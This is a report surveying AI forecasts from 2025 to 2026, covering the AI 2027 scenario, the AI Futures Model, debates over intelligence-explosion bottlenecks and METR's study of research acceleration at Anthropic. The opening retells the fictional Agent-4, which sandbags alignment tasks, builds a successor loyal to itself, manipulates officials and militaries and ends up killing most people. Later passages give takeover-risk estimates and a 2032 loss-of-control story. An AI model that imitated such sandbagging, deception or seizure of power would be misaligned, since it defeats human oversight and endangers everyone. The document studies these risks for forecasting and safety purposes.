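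AI 2027 describes a scenario in which researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs in September 2027 that their AI, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to its network, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a rival company, DeepCent, is two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, called "race", the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

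Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect and extend Agent-4's power. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and by December members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it for hours a day. "AI 2027" describes that December as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, and the economy grows very fast. The American and Chinese AIs each tell their own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, so both countries let them run new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029, the two governments sign a peace deal that replaces both AIs with a successor the AIs designed together. The governments believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the aims of the two AIs. In mid-2030, the successor kills almost everyone with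 biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

The dates in *AI 2027* and its ending rest on different assumptions, so a reader could accept one and doubt the other. Agent-4 turns against the company because its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where the company can check it. *AI 2027* says that if AIs still reasoned in readable English when they automated research, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more hopeful.

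### A most likely year that was not the median

In November 2025, the authors added a note to clarify their title. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI this capable to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, for example, was 2030.

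These two dates differ because a superhuman coder could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 75% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2027. So if it hasn't arrived by then, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

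### The AI Futures Model

By July 2025, changes to the forecast behind the scenario had moved its median a year and a half later. In December, the AI Futures Project replaced the separate calculations for the run-up and the takeoff with one simulation, the AI Futures Model.

The simulation follows a leading company's chips, staff and AI systems through repeated rounds of research. Coding labour and chips together determine how many experiments the company can run, and more of one helps little when the other is short. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. It uses those lessons to make its software more efficient, with diminishing returns as in the growth equation. More efficient software increases effective compute, which makes the AI better at coding and at choosing experiments in the next round. Once coding is fully automated, the outcome depends mainly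 on whether the AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the diminishing returns.

The team also used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. They chose a horizon at which AI could take over all coding and worked out when the trend would reach it. Each forecaster gave a range for every uncertain quantity, and the team ran many simulations with different values from those ranges.

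This model predicted full coding automation about three years later than the one behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. For example, work that would take four years at human speed would take two if AI made research twice as fast on average, but more than three if AI made it only 1.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now late 2029, and Lifland's was mid-2032.

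In the February 2026 comparison that put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace (later about 75%), Lifland and Kokotajlo also reported that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% depended on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging all the individual predictions gave 75%, though they considered that a worse guide. They estimated that company revenue was at about 80% of its predicted level, but that AI's speed-up of research was at only about 17%. Since that speed-up causes the takeoff in the scenario, the February results gave more reason for doubt than the overall 65% suggests.

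In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. METR had published a new version of its measurements showing a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 were in line with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

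The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), shortened timelines only slightly but added two forecasting methods. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen as effective compute grows. They preferred uplift, and extended the trend in uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast and the extra half doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

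### The November 2026 forecasts

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts much more. After a study inside Anthropic, METR had estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was multiplying the overall pace of progress by about 1.7, which they stress is a much bigger effect than a labour uplift of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of AI having this effect by November.

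On this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though this part of the story had been furthest behind in February. AI's effect on research may have grown that quickly, but the two comparisons used different evidence, and METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for May.

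They forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in six ways.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated, and to what degree | Late 2027 |
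| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful speed-up a year ago |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027, if there is a software intelligence explosion |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and Anthropic's automation levels all leave out any further speed-up from automation. If AI keeps making research faster, their dates are too late. But people may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the date from self-reported uplift too early.

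The earliest date comes from the only method that uses the full AI Futures Model. That method includes further automation, and in its median simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's effect must then grow more slowly than in most runs that reach 1.7 by November.

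A speed-up of 1.7 was so unlikely under the model that this filtering leaves only its most extreme simulations, which are a poor guide if the model itself is wrong. The team looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no strong conclusions. One likely cause is the assumption, which had pushed the dates back in December 2025, that AI would give only modest help before it could do all the coding.

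The six dates span less than a year and a half, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Several methods use METR's study or Anthropic's figures about its own work, so an error in either source could shift several dates at once.

Every author now thinks that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In the same update, they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They want a pause because they think companies are not on track to align such an AI researcher and China could probably steal the method for training it.

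Others who share much of their outlook are less sure. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome. But he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. In a discussion that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the economist Ege Erdil, gave about 20%, but both agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

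### Patel's argument from mathematics

Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this will lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

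His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI also produced hundreds of other important results. Patel attributes this to great persistence and an ability to combine ideas from many neighbouring fields.

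Toby Ord objects that proving things is only part of mathematics. Patel quotes him as seeing "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or discover profound new fields. If AI research also depends on asking such questions, success with well-defined problems is weak evidence that AI can take it over.

Patel accepts that AI has progressed much further at proving theorems than at developing theory, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord describes. He also argues that mathematics and AI research have opposite priorities. Mathematicians want to understand, so inventing topology matters more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. AI companies want algorithms that make training cheaper or models smarter, and don't much care whether anyone has a theory of why they work. Solving one narrow problem after another would therefore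 be worth far more in AI research than in mathematics.

He gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. By then, many researchers had seen that attention, one of its central ideas, could help networks train in parallel and pass information across long texts. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes that people could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that kept testing combinations of known ideas might have done so. The example is suggestive, but it is easier to see which ideas belong together after someone has combined them.

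Later that month, Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answered critics, including a reader who uses AI at work every day and said he was seeing nothing like this. Patel agreed that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and noted that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But his argument only requires AI to be good at AI research. He expects such AI to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that progress to improve AI's other skills.

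Cindy Wu raised the harder objection that researchers first need a score worth improving. She argued that much of the work in building general AI is turning vague ideas, such as good judgement, into tests that a model can't cheat on. Patel replied that researchers already have several good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that good methods tend to spread beyond the task they were invented for. The transformer came from work on translation, and developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding.

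Wu also said that Patel assumed AI would automate the creation of data. To study this, he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in a model's initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other subjects. This supports Patel's claim that an AI researcher could take over much of the work on data.

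Wu's objection still has some force. Predicting text is easy to measure, but a model can get better at it without getting better at running a long project. Patel's other tests cover more, though none measures everything people want from general AI. Testing an idea in AI research also takes more computing power than checking a finished proof by computer, because researchers may need a large training run to learn whether a new method still works at full scale. So even if AI research is easier than mathematics because it needs less theory, as Patel describes, it could still progress more slowly.

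### Christiano's forecast and his call for a pause

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. At OpenAI, he led alignment work and helped invent the now-standard method of training models on human feedback. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave his forecast to Patel as a private citizen in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

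Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI development did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply that superintelligence, if built within the year, would have a more than 30% chance of taking over in that time.

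A week earlier, Christiano had opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

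Christiano's reasoning is close to that of *AI 2027*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said his main worry for the very near term was the automation of AI development, because it could rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour in AI research. As evidence, he cited METR's findings at Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. His probabilities are personal judgements rather than the output of a published model, so others have no calculation to check, though they can dispute his reasons.

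Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep those algorithms secure. He singles out algorithms because they spread easily even without theft. If a company built a dangerous model and wanted to delay using it, someone could steal the model or the method behind it and race ahead. The company would then find it very hard to slow down, even if it could see that its AI was getting out of control. Better security has to come first because it makes a later slowdown possible.

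*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It says they reached internal messages or shared code, with enough access to copy most of the work on algorithms. It also gives an estimate that fixing the problem would take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve.

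Security alone would not make superintelligence safe. Christiano thinks better ways of scoring AI's work will help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, when people will have the least time to check it. Christiano acknowledges that few people share his view on a pause, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

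## The case for slower change

People who expect slower change make two different claims. The first is that even if AI takes over AI research, some part of the work will stay slow and hold back the rest. The second is that hospitals, factories and offices will need many years to make full use of even very capable AI. Either claim could be true without the other. AI might improve gradually while businesses put each new model to work within weeks, or a company could own a superintelligence while most people's jobs look much as they did the year before.

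### One slow step

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for running experiments. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks. If AI writes it instantly, the project still takes five. With half the work untouched, the whole can at most double in speed. The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

where u is the share of the work that AI leaves untouched and s is how much faster the rest becomes. If u is a tenth, the limit is ten.

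The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but doubts that this leads to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expected coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but no runaway after that.

The formula assumes that the slow part stays as it is. But researchers might shorten it by running smaller experiments, or by planning the project to need fewer of them. Most of the disagreement about bottlenecks is over how far they can do this. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who tried to calibrate the threshold listed the likely bottlenecks and wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

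### Computing power for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. In a software intelligence explosion, a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the computing power available for experiments, and would also need some to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share had started at 0.1%, it would have reached 10%.

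How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The table applies a standard formula to a laboratory where thinking and experiments start out equally important. AI supplies far more thinking, while the number of chips for experiments stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 100 times as much thinking | Highest possible speed |
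|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |

The first row is the same as the ten-week project. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate the real figure from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. The rows describe very different futures, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth.

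Eth and Davidson reply, in their 2025 paper for Forethought, that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can train ten times as many small models to a given level of ability. This reply holds only for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Some ideas only show their value at, say, a tenth of the size of the largest training run, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can run the same number of those tests however efficient its software becomes.

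Supporters of fast takeoff also imagine a company with OpenAI's chips but with researchers who think a tenth as fast. If chips were all that mattered, this company would keep up with OpenAI, which hardly anyone believes. This thought experiment doesn't refute even the most pessimistic row of the table, in which the slower company would work at 18% of OpenAI's speed, while a hundredfold increase in thinking would only double OpenAI's speed. But sceptics do need to explain why today's number of human researchers would happen to be near the point where more thinking stops helping.

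Of the bottlenecks inside the laboratory, a shortage of computing power has the strongest case behind it. Even Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that some algorithmic advances pay off only when models get bigger. Without growth in training compute, algorithmic progress might be half as fast, which would halve the returns to research. That would lower Forethought's later estimate of those returns from 1.2 to 0.6, below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

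A company could relieve part of the shortage for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research. But this would speed up research only once, and the company would lose the revenue from those chips.

Training time is a less serious obstacle. In work for Forethought, Ord showed that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows progress far faster than today's.

### Data that does not exist yet

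Models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, lists parts of AI research that people learn from experience, such as research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even an AI that learned more efficiently would still lack this data, which would take months or years to produce.

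Forethought gives the fullest reply. It accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on coding but much less on choosing good experiments. Forethought expects two further problems once AI does the research, but considers both minor.

Developers now improve their AI's training data by filtering it and by paying experts for better examples. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI surpasses the experts, people can no longer supply better examples, so the AI has to produce examples better than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by inventing harder tasks with answers it can check.

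The other problem is that little has been written about new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. An AI that invents something equally important will have only its own notes, and may understand its invention less well than it understood human ones. It could match human researchers on today's methods and then fall behind them on the methods it invents.

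Developers can pay to solve this, for example by having AI write the missing tutorials. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of an explosion. It also argues that the problems would not stop progress from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. In the earlier worked example, the first three doublings of efficiency took 6, 4.9 and 4.0 months. If each took 50% longer, the doublings would take 9, 7.3 and 5.9 months, so each would still be shorter than the one before.

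The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. In that example, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by 23% with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. No one has measured this yet, because no AI has gone far enough beyond human methods to encounter it. For now, the lack of data is a better reason to expect takeoff to come late than to expect it to be slow.

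### Taste, and results that are hard to check

Poor research taste slows progress most when chips are scarce. Suppose one idea in fifty works and a company has enough chips to test a hundred ideas a month. It will make about two discoveries a month. A researcher who could reject half the bad ideas without testing them would raise that to almost four. Another thousand programmers would not raise it at all, because the company would still have only enough chips for a hundred tests.

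The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues, who found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and Trehan and Chopra, who found weaknesses in how AI chose and executed ideas. Those who expect a fast takeoff think companies can train taste like any other skill, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with research whose results are easy to score. A developer can check whether an existing model runs more efficiently by timing it, but may need a large training run to find out whether a new network design is better. AI companies' published test results fit this expectation. On optimisation problems, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging.

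Some of the easily checked gains will also run out. If a program already uses half of what a chip can theoretically do, it can be made at most twice as fast on that chip. The general measures of progress that Patel proposes make results easier to judge, but don't make the training runs cheaper.

### Naam's measurements

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the feedback is too weak, whatever the exact bottleneck. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than the tests suggest. Impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

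Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who found a much smaller gap than he did. They estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 9% to research effort, against a threshold of 15%. If Naam's threshold is the same, his estimate is 1.5% to 3% per point. The 16-point gain that Cunningham and colleagues associate with a fourfold labour uplift would then have raised research effort by only 27% to 60%. This is somewhat less than the 70% increase that Lifland and colleagues drew from METR's study of Anthropic, but compatible with the low end of METR's range.

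In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added evidence on how AI performs in companies' everyday work. Forecasters often convert a model's score on the Epoch index into a METR time horizon, and Naam compared such conversions with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. All the horizons are for 80% reliability, stricter than the usual 50%.

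| Forecast horizon | Compared with OpenAI's in-house figure | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the same models' index scores | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| Taken from the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Converted for the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row implies an in-house horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecasting method predicted.

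These numbers are a good reason to distrust any forecast that treats a test score as a measure of office work. They are weaker evidence about the intelligence explosion. An 80% standard is strict for real tasks, because some may be impossible. If one task in ten were impossible, a model would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80%. At the usual 50% standard, Redwood Research put the horizon on AI companies' internal work at a third to half of METR's figure, a much smaller gap than at 80%. Unreliable AI can also speed up research if people can easily notice its failures.

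Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has published less detailed data and may be further ahead. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's study as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies and says he could be wrong. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the September essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way.

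The best evidence against bottlenecks in the laboratory would be a company whose stock of research chips stayed about the same for a year or two while each doubling of software efficiency came sooner than the last. Companies are now adding chips too quickly for anyone to observe this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier test: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, the shortage of chips would not be limiting progress much. Naam's view would be harder to defend if the 80%-reliability time horizons of companies' in-house models rose from minutes to days, or if companies' data showed that each index point added more than 15% to research effort.

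### AI as normal technology

None of this settles how quickly AI would change life outside the laboratory. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for slow change. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society, and they reject the view that AI is like a separate species.

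Their argument separates three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, developers turn those methods into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications. A new training method can spread through the industry in months. Turning it into a product that reads X-rays takes longer, because the developer has to find out where it fails on real patients. Adoption is slower still, because a hospital has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and work out who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

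Electricity followed this pattern. Early factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Better motors alone could not have brought those gains much sooner.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Regulators and hospitals want evidence from real use before they rely on a new tool, and measuring patients' five-year survival takes five years, however capable the software is. Even an emergency may not speed up procedures much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. They suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring 15 days'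 public notice.

The effects of AI on business have so far been small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, respondents expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These results are consistent with slow adoption, but also with the last years before a sudden change, and executives have no special insight into future AI.

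Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They add that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood the thesis. Their thesis does not depend on AI progress stalling, so AI's mathematical results of 2026 do not refute it.

In a July 2026 lecture to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. But he also argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, with people and AI working together. In November, when he and Kapoor founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, the three took a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses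 to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do. They criticise AI company chiefs who predict that a century of progress will fit into a few years.

### How fast AI could learn ordinary jobs

Forethought challenges the idea that learning each job must take years. It distinguishes a trained network from the method used to train it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same training method can produce networks that master either game. Similarly, human learning evolved among hunters, and people now use it for physics and accounting. If AI researchers discovered a training method as efficient as human learning, it would probably work for ordinary jobs too, even if they had developed it entirely on computer tasks.

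Such an AI would still need to observe people doing the work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share the recordings, since their know-how protects them from competitors. But an AI company could pay them well, or train a version that only they could use. Once one firm in an industry had adopted AI, its rivals would find it hard not to follow. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

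Competition can bankrupt a logistics firm that ignores cheaper AI, but courts and public hospitals don't face that pressure. So the two views may each be right about a different part of the economy, with warehouses and software firms changing in a year or two and medicine taking much longer. Adoption also requires more than an AI that has learned the job. A firm whose AI does the accounts perfectly could still spend years deciding who should sign them.

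MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that institutions are slow but see this mainly as a danger. They ask readers to imagine that the past century had produced all the same technology while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would have had about a tenth of the time to think about each new weapon or discovery. On this view, technology could advance too quickly for the people meant to control it, so slow institutions would not necessarily protect society.

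### Factories that don't wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about how existing organisations take up AI. AI could instead run new industry from the start, with robots building more robots, as in the chip production loop. The new factories would have no old layout to rearrange and few staff to retrain. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and think explosive industrial growth would probably follow.

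They start from the amount of thinking devoted to research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes an amount comparable to humans, the total suddenly starts growing much faster. They expect large gains in mathematics and computational biology and smaller ones in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

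An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. If a self-building robot industry started at 0.1% of today's world output and doubled every year, it would still be only about 3% of that output after five years, and people could reasonably describe the change so far as slow. After ten years, it would be as large as today's world economy.

It is uncertain whether anything could double so quickly. The first factories would need human builders, and new mines, power lines and permits take years. Nobody has yet built a factory that makes its own replacement without people. Rapid industrial growth is therefore much more speculative than rapid progress in software, which can run on existing chips.

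The slow-adoption view could be tested fairly once a company had a Superhuman AI Researcher or something close to it. If AI then took over most work in ordinary competitive firms within a year or two, as Forethought expects, Narayanan would be wrong that no laboratory milestone could have such a sudden effect. If hospitals and air traffic controllers also quickly handed decisions to AI, that would be even stronger evidence against him and Kapoor. A robot industry that kept doubling every year, with robots doing most of the construction, would show that growth could bypass slow organisations altogether.

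### A takeoff in the 2030s

Slower progress can still lead to a takeoff. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* puts the automation of coding at the end of 2032, after years of steady growth. Its author wrote it on three Sundays and no longer fully endorses some of the details, but considers it a very central account of how AI might develop.

The delay comes from the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work. By early 2030 in the story, the best AI can handle month-long tasks at 80% reliability on an extended version of METR's old test set. On a new set that more closely resembles real programming, it can handle only eight-hour tasks, and this length doubles every eight months. Companies struggle to train AI on long, complicated tasks because they have no cheap way to tell whether it is doing well. AI makes research at the leading companies only 40% faster.

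Meanwhile, AI companies' revenue reaches $10 trillion a year in 2032, and AI does about half of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy. World economic growth has averaged 6% a year. China has 200 million robots and is building another 100 million a year at about $2,000 each, while the United States has 40 million that cost five times as much. The slow period lasts long enough for industry to matter, which gives China a better chance than it has in *AI 2027*.

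The story then splits into a fast and a slow version. In the fast version, the AI that automates coding already has the research taste of a typical researcher. The leading company gives its research five times as many chips, and a month later the AI matches the best human researchers. It soon helps invent methods that need about a thousandth of the data, and superintelligence arrives by the end of summer 2033. In the slow version, AI learns on the job from what its users do, and its research taste starts at about the 30th percentile of the companies' researchers. It reaches the top human level in late 2034, in China, and AI researchers better than any human follow in spring 2035.

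Neither version ends safely. In the fast one, an American company loses control of an AI that is fond of people for a while and then loses interest in them. In the slow one, sabotage between the United States and China leads to a war, which China wins with AI that obeys its leaders. The author stresses that China wins because slower takeoff favours its industry, and that this is not a judgement about which country is better at keeping AI under control.

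Naam's figures happen to fit the story's timetable well. Starting from OpenAI's 12 minutes in autumn 2026, a horizon that doubled every eight months would reach eight hours in spring 2030. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo used in April for METR's tests, it would get there in summer 2028. The companies' in-house figures for 2027 should show which rate is closer.

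## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The fast and slow views differ most directly on how much AI already speeds up AI research. AI companies hold nearly all the data that could settle this, and Toner and colleagues wrote in 2026 that outsiders depended on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". In November, METR published a study based on much closer access to one company, Anthropic.

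### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

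Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

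| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1–2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because a model that goes from solving 90% of a test to 98% may have improved a little or a lot, depending on how hard the last few tasks are. This problem is getting worse because Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks on many of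 its tests.

The result of 1.4 lies just outside the interval. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The choice of starting date matters too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, gives two figures for how much the slope of Anthropic's index steepened, 1.86 and 4.28, depending on where the analyst puts the break. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was.

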